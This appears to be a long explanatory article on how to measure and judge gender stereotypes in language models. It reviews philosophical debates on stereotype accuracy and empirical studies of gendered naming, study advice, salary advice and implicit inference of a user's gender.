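In the example, women are 83% of the people who love pink, but only 10% of women love pink. Stegenga (2024), in *The Natural Probability Theory of Stereotypes*, calls it a fallacy to treat two such percentages as the same. The mistake is easy to make in everyday language because a sentence such as "women like pink" doesn't specify how many women do. It can mean that most women like pink, which is false in the example, or that women like pink more often than men do, which is true, since they are five times as likely to choose it. A listener may accept the sentence because women like pink more often than men, and later take it to mean that most women like pink.

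In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) offer a mathematical model of how people come to exaggerate real differences between groups. They start from the "kernel of truth" hypothesis that stereotypes have some basis in fact. In their model, the traits that come to mind first are those more common in a group than in a comparison group, and people then overestimate how common these traits are. For example, people think of Florida's residents as elderly because Florida has a larger share of people over 65 than the rest of the United States, but only about 17% of Floridians are that old.

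In one version of the model, people multiply the true share of each trait by a ratio, which is the trait's share in the group divided by its share in the comparison group. They then rescale the results to add up to 100%:

believed share = (true share × ratio^θ) ÷ (sum of the same product over all traits)

The number θ sets the strength of the distortion, and at zero there is none. If θ is 1, the product is 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 for women and pink, and 0.90 × (0.90 ÷ 0.98), or about 0.83, for women and all other colours. The believed share of women who love pink is therefore 0.50 ÷ 1.33, or 38%, instead of 10%. The same calculation reduces the figure for men from 2% to 0.4%, so the believed gap between women and men is about 37 percentage points instead of 8.

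The model predicts especially inaccurate stereotypes when the most common trait is the same in both groups. In the example, most women and most men prefer a colour other than pink, so pink is not typical of women even though it best distinguishes them from men. Bordalo and colleagues found the predicted exaggeration in Americans' beliefs about the political views of Democrats and Republicans. They report that some studies of beliefs about gender found them roughly accurate, while others found exaggeration.

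The philosopher Lawrence Blum rejects the phrase "kernel of truth". In *Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (2004), he argues that a stereotype implies that a large majority of a group has some trait, while a comparison between groups does not. On this view, "women love pink" is false or misleading, even though the separate claim that more women than men love pink is true.

Asking a model to name a person who likes pink tests only how it guesses gender from a colour preference. To find out whether the model also exaggerates how many women like pink, a tester has to reverse the request, for example by asking a hundred times for a female character's favourite colour. In the invented population, a model that answered "pink" 60 times would be greatly exaggerating, even if the mix of male and female names it gave to people who love pink matched the population exactly.

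A tester can also ask the model directly what percentage of women prefer pink, but its answer may not predict what it writes in stories. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian make a similar distinction for people, between statistical beliefs about how many members of a group have a trait and generic beliefs such as "women like pink". They use it to question the claim that stereotypes are largely accurate. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a reply published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, objects that mistakes about generic statements such as "ducks lay eggs" don't directly show how accurate people's beliefs about other people are.

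### The case for answering evenly

Whether an association matches reality does not settle how a model should answer. One view, which Kalhor and Bahrak take for their own prompts, is that a model's answers should feature women and men equally often when the prompt gives no gender. People who read many of the model's stories will then meet female boxers and men who love pink, and developers won't have to decide which country's statistics to follow.

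The best reply is that equal treatment is sometimes a mistake. Angelina Wang, who led the survey of everyday objects described earlier, argues this with Phan and two other co-authors in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). They point out that American law on compulsory military service applies to men and not to women, so a model has to distinguish between them to describe the law correctly. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treat ignoring group differences as the ideal.

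They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions on eight topics. Half of the questions require a model to distinguish between two groups, and the other half require it to treat them alike. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness measures how reliably the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. Suppose a model chooses the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions from the first half and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of 1,000 questions from the second half. Its difference awareness is 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75. Random answers would score about 0.33 on both.

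Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Instructions to be unbiased lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For instance, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither women nor men were. A developer who uses such an instruction to get more female boxers in stories should check that the model still answers factual questions about boxing correctly.

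Newer models have similar difficulties. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is a simpler rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether group membership should matter before answering each question. Of the five methods they compared, this one gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. However, they left out the factual questions, so their results do not show whether this method would prevent factual mistakes.

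These findings are evidence against equal treatment as a general rule, but much weaker evidence against evenly split answers about invented characters. Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tests, which have factual answers, from normative tests, which depend on stated values, and correlation tests, in which the prompt doesn't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Asking for the name of someone who likes pink is a correlation test, so a tester has to specify its purpose before calling an answer wrong.

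For some requests of this kind, Wang and colleagues point to a way to avoid choosing a gender. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" can mean "she is a doctor" or "he is a doctor", and Google Translate has offered users both translations.

### The case for matching the population

Another position is that a model's answers should follow real proportions. If half of the boxers in its stories are women, readers may not realise that few women box. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, counts language that misrepresents the distribution of social groups as a harm. Blum also warns against denying sound comparisons between groups, because figures on income, health and education help to reveal injustice.

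The main objection is that a small group can almost disappear. Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, call inadequate representation of a group "erasure". They note that female surgeons exist in the United States, though there may be fewer of them than male surgeons, and argue that a group's size should not unduly determine its prominence.

This objection applies most strongly to a model that always chooses the majority, but it can also apply to one that matches real proportions. If 1% of boxers are women, the second model will name a woman in about one answer in a hundred, and most users will never see one. Dev and colleagues want diversity to remain visible whatever a group's size, but a tester can't work out from this principle how many women would be enough.

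Matching the population also requires reliable figures for it, as the mistaken claim about Iran's engineering graduates shows.

### The case for counting only harm

A third position is that a skewed association matters only if it harms someone. If a model gives men's names to 60% of characters who like green, it is hard to say who is harmed. Time spent correcting this could go towards associations with clearer consequences.

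A survey by Blodgett and colleagues supports part of this argument. They found that researchers used the word "bias" for many different behaviours, often without explaining what was wrong with them, and that 16% of the papers they surveyed gave only a vague motivation or none. They ask researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, between groups. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that the group exists. A story generator that never portrays engineers as women could do representational harm without affecting anyone's job application.

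People who count only harmful associations may recognise only material losses as harms. Some papers in the survey justified studying stereotypes by imagining later effects on job application screening, without measuring those effects. Although 21% of the papers mentioned allocational harms as a motivation, only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps to maintain social hierarchies.

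This answers the narrow version of the position. But if representational harm counts, someone still has to find out which portrayals cause it, and researchers' intuitions may differ from other people's.

### Experiments with image-search errors

In the survey of everyday objects, Wang and colleagues asked participants to report the stereotypes that Americans hold, not their own beliefs. An object counted as stereotyped if more than half of the people asked about it linked it with women or with men. Only 13 of the 80 objects met this standard, including handbags for women and trucks for men. Nobody linked 18 of the objects, such as carrots and traffic lights, with either gender.

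Participants often disagreed about why an object was stereotyped. For example, they attributed the link between women and cats to the phrase "cat lady", to women's supposed preference for cats over dogs, and to the use of "kitten" and "cougar" for women. Of the classified reasons why a stereotype was harmful, 40% were that it restricted what people may do, and 26% were that it told people what they should do. One participant said that linking women with dining tables makes people look down on a man who cooks dinner.

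The researchers then studied the effects of mistakes in photo search. They asked 600 people to imagine searching their own phone for an object, such as an oven. The results showed five pictures that contained an oven and three that did not. For one group, all three mistaken pictures showed women, which reinforces a stereotype. For another, all three showed men, which violates it. A third group saw the same pictures as the first but imagined searching for a bowl, which survey participants had not linked strongly with either gender. The researchers also ran a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes.

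Participants then answered questions about who uses such objects, who usually looks after the home, how warm and competent women are, and how they felt about women. They also labelled and described new pictures. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour.

This result does not show that stereotyped output is harmless. Participants saw one kind of error in a short session, while any real effect may build up over years. Earlier studies did find very small changes in beliefs about how many women and men work in an occupation.

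Participants objected to some of the errors. In one experiment, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found different errors, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In another, 300 people used the same scale to rate feelings such as being upset, irritated or ashamed. That experiment drew on a second survey, in which more than half of the participants considered 249 of 600 objects stereotyped. The table shows how much worse people rated errors that reinforced a stereotype than other errors. A negative number means they rated the other errors worse.

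| Comparison | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people: reinforcing or neutral error | 1.06 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| 100 people: reinforcing or violating error | 0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 300 people: reinforcing or neutral error | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 300 people: reinforcing or violating error | 0.25 | −0.34 |

Women consistently rated errors that reinforced stereotypes as worse. Men in the larger experiment rated errors that violated stereotypes as worse, mostly because of how they rated errors about objects that people wear, such as lipstick and skirts. For these objects, the published estimates imply that men rated a violating error almost one point worse than a reinforcing one, while women rated it only about 0.2 points worse. For other objects, men's ratings of the two kinds of error hardly differed.

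Wang and colleagues suggest that the ratings may reflect hostility towards transgender people, or that some men may have felt the errors threatened their masculinity. They argue that, if so, developers should give these complaints less weight. This is reasonable, but the experiment did not measure participants' motives. Giving some complaints less weight also makes it harder to use harm as the only standard, because developers need another principle to decide whose discomfort should count.

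The results concern factual mistakes, such as photo search finding an oven in a picture without one, so they apply only indirectly to language models that invent characters. A model makes no factual mistake when it names a pink-loving character Emma. The participants were also limited to English-speaking women and men recruited online. The finding about clothing may still be relevant to pink, because a man's dislike of a story about a boy who loves pink would not by itself show that the story is harmful.

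### Whether an accurate generalisation can wrong someone

Many gender associations are partly true, unlike photo-search errors. Philosophers disagree about whether a true generalisation can be a stereotype and whether judging someone by it can be wrong. Blum uses "stereotype" only for false or misleading generalisations that people hold on to despite evidence against them. By this definition, someone who believed that Midwesterners are unfriendly, but gave up the belief after meeting friendly ones, held a false belief but not a stereotype. Blum also argues that a false belief about other people can be bad even if it causes no harm, because it can be disrespectful.

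In *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, Erin Beeghly argues that the definition of a stereotype should not require it to be false. Beeghly discusses *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 US Supreme Court case about children born abroad to unmarried parents, one of whom was an American citizen. American mothers could pass on their citizenship almost automatically, while fathers had to meet extra conditions before the child turned 18. The majority upheld the law, and Justice Kennedy wrote that mothers' greater opportunity to form a bond with their children was not a stereotype. Justice O'Connor disagreed, arguing that a gender stereotype may be true of most people and still be an unacceptable basis for a law.

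Beeghly sides with O'Connor. If only false generalisations count as stereotypes, people can defend an unfair rule by showing that the generalisation behind it is accurate. The father in the case had raised his son in Texas since the boy was six, so a general statement about fathers did not describe him.

Blum can also object to such treatment without calling the generalisation a stereotype. When he wrote, Latino students had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. Blum thought this could justify a teacher in watching for early signs of trouble, but not in treating a particular student as likely to drop out. So part of the disagreement is about the word "stereotype" rather than about how to treat people.

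Beeghly argues in *Stereotyping as Discrimination* that people can wrongfully discriminate in thought, even if they never express the thought. The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even when it fits the evidence, as when a waiter expects a customer to tip badly because of the customer's race. One objection is that people should believe what their evidence supports. A defender of Basu's view can answer that a belief which could wrong someone needs stronger evidence than a group average.

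Philosophers also disagree about what makes stereotyping wrong. Blum holds that all stereotyping involves failing to see people as individuals. Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* gives that objection a more limited role. According to Puddifoot's *Book Review* (2026), Beeghly argues in a later book that stereotyping can be wrong for many reasons, including disrespect, harm and inequality, and that none of them applies in every case. Puddifoot objects that this leaves no clear way to settle disputes about particular cases.

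These arguments matter most when a model makes assumptions about a real person, because a fictional boxer cannot be wronged. Suppose a model calls a user who studies engineering "he". Even if most engineering students are men, the model would misgender the women among them. It could avoid this by using "you" or asking, so the accuracy of the generalisation is a weak defence.

### Questions for judging a result

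A tester can work through the following questions in order:

1. Does the model show a category effect, or only an overall lean?
2. How does the female share compare with the real proportion in the relevant population?
3. Do people in that population hold a matching stereotype?
4. Does the model exaggerate the link when the tester reverses the request, or stick to it despite evidence against it?
5. Do its answers treat the link as a rule about how women or men should be?
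6. Who could the answers harm in the intended use, and how?

Measurement can largely answer the first five questions, but the last also requires a value judgement, which the tester should state openly. The fourth question is based on Blum's idea that stereotypes resist evidence. A tester could add that most members of a character's boxing club are women and see whether the model still gives only men's names. The fifth concerns prescriptive stereotypes, the subject of *An Account of Normative Stereotyping*. Stories are more useful than names for answering it because they can show how other characters react.

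The models that Kalhor and Bahrak tested gave women's names far more often for pink than for black, and Cohen's survey of American parents suggests that this was a reasonable guess. But few women in that survey preferred pink, so a model that made it the favourite colour of half its female characters would be repeating a stereotype. Linking pink with a woman's name once does little identifiable harm. A publisher of children's books has more reason for concern, especially if the model's stories contain no boys who like pink or if other children always tease the boys who do.

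For boxing, the near absence of women's names matches a common stereotype. Judging whether the models exaggerated requires knowing what share of boxers in the relevant country are women. If the share were at least 5%, a model that matched it would have less than a 1% chance of producing no women in a hundred independent answers (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 at 5%), so a complete absence would be strong evidence of exaggeration. The likely representational harm is erasure. A story that treats every female boxer as strange would add a prescriptive stereotype.

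A model that names only men as engineers reflects the majority but omits a substantial minority. To establish what people believe about engineers now, a tester would need a newer survey than the British one from the 1980s. In careers material for teenagers, such answers could suggest that engineering is not for girls, which would be a representational harm. If an employer uses the model to assess applicants, the main concern is allocational harm. The tester would have to give the model matched applications from women and men, because the names it gives imaginary engineers cannot show how it treats real candidates.

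## Following an association into advice and decisions

A naming test gives the model a category, such as engineering, and records which gender it chooses. When a student asks what to study, the conversation may already include the student's gender, and the model suggests a field. To check whether gender changes the advice, a tester can run a paired test, sending the same request twice with only the gender changed. One version might begin "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man".

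### Running a paired test

A tester can state the gender of the person asking for advice or suggest it with a first name. Stating it is unambiguous, but people seldom mention their gender when they ask for advice. First names are more natural, but they can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, so a tester should use several for each gender.

Models choose words partly at random, so even two answers to the same woman will differ. Zheng (2024), in *Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to recommend ten majors to students with different test scores and backgrounds. Zheng compared the lists using the Jaccard coefficient, the number of majors on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Among students in the top 20%, the coefficient between men's lists and those for students of unspecified gender was 0.336, compared with 0.301 for women's lists.

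These figures correspond to about 5.0 and 4.6 shared majors out of ten. About half the list changed when the request included the word "male", but nearly as many majors might have changed if the model had answered the original request again. Zheng does not report how much such repeated answers overlapped, so the effect of gender is hard to separate from ordinary variation.

### Recommended fields of study

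Zheng also scored each list for STEM majors. A STEM major earned 10 points in first place, 9 in second, and so on, and Zheng divided the total by 10. For students at the 50th percentile of a California science test, the average score was 0.98 for men and 0.77 for women. Scores for men and women did not differ significantly among the top 20% or bottom 10% of students. Zheng found no significant difference between women and men when comparing the meanings of the recommended majors.

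Zheng concluded that an average male student was about 1.25 times as likely as a female one to receive a STEM recommendation. But the score is not a probability, because it also rises when the same major moves up the list. Its scale is also unclear, because a sample answer in the paper with STEM subjects in the first eight places would score 5.2 by Zheng's formula, far above either average. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023.

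In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on advice about master's degrees. A simulated student stated a gender, a nationality and a financial background, and asked for three universities with suitable programmes. In another version, the student also described a strong record in a particular undergraduate subject. The researchers combined three genders, three financial backgrounds and 40 nationalities, and ran each request ten times.

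The researchers report that the models steered women towards social sciences and men towards engineering and computing. Women with an engineering background still received many suggestions in social policy. The researchers give no significance test for this pattern, but if it is reliable, it matters more than a difference in the basic version, because the models had direct evidence of what the student was good at.

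They also scored how well the recommended programmes matched the student's interests, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The table shows these scores beside the most common recommendation in a simpler test, where the student mentioned only a gender.

| Model | Match, women | Match, men | Top programme, women | Top programme, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.45 | 0.51 | Business administration | Business administration in economics |
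| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.79 | Data science | Computer science |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.79 | Computer science | Computer science |

All three models gave men better matches, but the published averages are hard to reconcile. Every simulated student had both a gender and a financial background, so averaging the scores by either should give roughly the same overall figure. For Llama, the three genders average 0.70 and the three financial backgrounds average 0.63, a difference two-thirds as large as the gap between women and men. Very uneven numbers of usable answers could explain this, but Shailya and colleagues do not say whether that happened.

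In the simpler test, the top recommendation differed little between women and men, though the rest of their lists may have differed. The difference was much larger for transgender students, to whom Gemma and Llama most often recommended gender studies and Mistral recommended social work.

The request is fairly realistic, since students do ask chatbots where to apply, but the self-description is less so because few applicants would say they have a "high-class" financial background. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results show what such advice can look like, but not what a current chatbot would recommend.

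### Code that scores applicants

A model can also affect a student's prospects by helping a university choose between applicants. *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 11 models to write a short program that scores applicants for each of 320 majors. The instructions listed relevant information, such as grades and recommendation letters, and details that should not count, such as gender. The researchers then checked whether the programs gave extra points to women or men.

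This shows whether the model would build gender into a decision, but it is not strictly a paired test, because the model writes one program for everyone instead of judging two matched applicants. On average, the models left gender out of 56% of the admissions programs. When they included it, most favoured women, the opposite of what a tester might expect from the stereotype of science as a male field.

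Du and colleagues combined two results into a FairScore. R is the share of programs that leave the attribute out, and E measures how evenly the remaining programs distribute points between groups, from 0 to 1:

FairScore = R + E − R × E

A model can therefore score well either by ignoring gender or by favouring women and men equally often. For gender in admissions, GPT-4o had an R of 0.63 and a FairScore of 0.90. CodeLlama-13B scored 0.27 on both, so its E was about zero, which means that when the model used gender, it nearly always favoured the same one.

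The FairScore does not show how many points an applicant gained, or whether those points would have changed the decision. The request is also artificial, because a university that listed gender among the inputs would already be implying that the program should use it, and an ordinary request might never mention gender.

### Career advice from newer models

Tests of newer models have found gender differences in career advice. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) studied advice on negotiating a job offer. The first set of requests was based on how professionals had used an AI coaching tool. The simulated candidates were marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants who stated their gender and asked open-ended questions. Across 6,000 answers, the recommended salary averaged $2,408 higher for men.

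In the second experiment, four models gave 80,000 answers to prompts that signalled gender only through names and pronouns. Every model recommended more money to men on average. The gap was $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B. The standardised differences ranged from small to moderate (d = 0.14 to 0.56). With 20,000 answers per model, even a trivial gap could be statistically significant, so these effect sizes are more informative than the p-values.

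The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although the candidates had said nothing about children or preferences. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate how strongly they associated each item with caring for a family or earning its income. The more strongly the adults associated an item with caregiving, the less the models prioritised it for men relative to women (a correlation of −0.71).

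The first experiment found a similar pattern with questions more natural than a request to rank 25 terms. In those answers, 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women. That percentage does not measure how often childcare support came up, or how many women would have received such advice. The experiments also did not measure what real candidates would ask for after receiving the advice.

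Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, found no significant difference in how much information models gave women and men about education, jobs, money or health, taking each area as a whole. They collected real questions from sites such as Reddit and Quora and added a gender where necessary, creating a set of around 870. Answers to individual questions often differed, but some favoured women and others favoured men.

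The absence of an overall gap does not rule out unequal advice, since a model could recommend nursing to a woman and engineering to a man in equally detailed answers. Differences on individual questions are also hard to interpret unless they exceed the differences between repeated answers to the same person. Still, the questions came from people who wanted help, so the result is more relevant to everyday use than a similar result from invented prompts.

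### From a hobby to an assumed gender

A user who never mentions gender may still receive gendered answers if the model infers their gender from something else. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, call this implicit personalisation. They simulated conversations in which a user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations all the topics were neutral, such as bread or watching films, and in others they were stereotypical of one group, such as beer for men or clothing design for women.

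After six rounds, the researchers gave the model prompts whose answers might reveal an assumption about gender, such as a request for a story about the user's favourite hobby. The table shows the percentage of answers that referred only to the gender in question.

| Model | Female, neutral topics | Female, feminine topics | Male, neutral topics | Male, masculine topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.4% | 40.2% | 19.8% | 34.6% |
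| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 20.9% | 7.7% | 8.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | 15.0% | 20.9% | 26.5% |

The topics had a large effect on Gemma's answers and very little effect on Llama's. But when the simulated user asked "What is my gender?", none of the models named the stereotyped gender, so a tester who relied on this direct question would have missed the effect.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's gender from a model's internal numbers. After feminine topics, it classified Gemma's user as female 92.6% of the time, compared with 35.6% after neutral ones. This shows that the model holds information about gender, but not that the information changes its advice.

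Stating a gender reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The probe still classified 41.4% of Gemma's users as female when they introduced themselves as men and then discussed feminine topics. The share of revealing answers that referred only to a woman rose from 0.6% to 8.6%. Results were worse for non-binary users, whom the probe classified as female more often than as non-binary after feminine topics.

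The researchers then used the probe to push each model's internal numbers towards the gender or other group that the user had stated. With this push, the models assigned the highest probability to the stated group in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. Without it, Gemma did so in 51.2% of conversations with men who discussed feminine topics and in hardly any with non-binary users. But pushing too hard made the models answer with only the group's name.

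The method worked poorly when users had not stated a gender. This is the more common case, since a person asking for a recipe, for example, has no reason to state one. Pushing the models towards "no information" in these cases generally made their answers mention the stereotyped group more often.

The simulated users were also unusually consistent, and six stereotypical topics in a row give much stronger clues about gender than one mention of ballet. The researchers measured whether answers revealed an assumed gender, not whether the user received worse recommendations.

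### Student writing with a biased assistant

Advice can also influence what people write about someone else. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 university students write a career plan for a fictional graduate, who was either a woman or a man. Only the name and pronouns in the graduate's biography differed. Some students wrote alone, while the others used an assistant based on Llama 3.3 70B, with hidden instructions either to consider only the graduate's skills and experience or to suggest stereotypical jobs.

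The researchers measured how many sentences in each essay were agentic, meaning they described achievement or independence. They also checked whether the graduate's gender holds more than 60% of American jobs in the recommended occupation.

| Assistant | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women | Stereotypical occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45.0% |
| Neutral instructions | 67.6% | 64.4% | 39.0% |
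| Biased instructions | 72.3% | 48.1% | 71.4% |

The biased assistant mainly changed essays about women. Students who used it recommended a mostly female occupation for 70% of the women, compared with 15% among students who used the neutral assistant. No student who used either assistant reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions.

The evidence that the biased group differed from students who wrote alone is weaker for agentic language, because those students also described men as more agentic. Based on the published averages and spreads, the biased group's gap was about 1.7 standard errors above theirs, just short of the usual threshold for significance. For occupations, the biased group differed significantly from both other groups.

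Hossain and colleagues showed that students can adopt an assistant's stereotypes, but their biased assistant was instructed to stereotype, so its effect does not show how much bias an ordinary assistant would pass on. The results from the neutral assistant do not show this either, because it was instructed to focus on skills and experience. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an assistant with no measurable gender bias produced none in students' peer reviews.

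### Suggestions about sports and colours

None of these studies tested whether models suggest different sports or colours to women and men. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not test colours, and they combined hobbies with food, drinks and character traits, so their results cannot show the effect of a particular sport. In *Exposing the Unsaid*, the base model produced "soccer player" after men's names, but it was completing a sentence rather than making a recommendation to a user.

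A tester could ask a model which sport would suit a nine-year-old who likes running and lives near a swimming pool, changing only whether the prompt says "daughter", "son" or "child". Comparing the other two answers with the one for "child" would show whether the advice for girls or for boys departs further from the model's usual answer. To test colours, the tester could ask what colour to paint the child's bedroom. If the answers differed, the tester would still need to check for a good reason, such as a local club that accepts only boys.

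Testing the effect of a hobby on later advice requires more care, because a boxer and a figure skater may have different needs. The tester could have each ask an unrelated question, such as which degree to choose, first without stating a gender and then saying she is a woman. If the difference between the answers they get shrinks, the model was probably using the sport as a clue to gender. Any remaining difference could come from the sport itself, or from the model giving the stereotype more weight than the user's own statement.

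### Why a naming test may not predict advice

A model can show a strong association in a naming test and still give men and women identical advice. Suppose a model gives men's names to 90% of engineering students. In a population with that same share, equal numbers of women and men, and 10% of all students choosing engineering, 18% of men and 2% of women would study it. If another field were the most popular with both genders, a model that recommended only the likeliest field would give everyone the same answer. Taking grades and interests into account could further reduce the role of gender.

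Conversely, a model might name women and men as managers equally often and still advise women to ask for lower salaries. Developers may also have trained a model to treat users alike without changing how it chooses characters for stories.

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) examined whether artificial tests predict bias in more realistic tasks. They gave seven models three artificial tests about gender and occupations. One used the WinoBias sentences, and another measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, describe a typical user to a product designer, and write a paragraph for someone learning English.

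The model that appeared least biased in an artificial test was the least biased in a realistic task no more often than chance would predict. Results from the three realistic tasks were also largely unrelated to one another, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still produce skewed language exercises.

Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the study is only indirect evidence about advice because none of its tasks involved advising a user of known gender. But if two kinds of writing about occupations do not predict each other, we have little reason to assume that a list of names will predict recommendations. A college testing a chatbot for applicants would learn more by using questions its own applicants have asked, keeping their grades and interests and changing only the gender.
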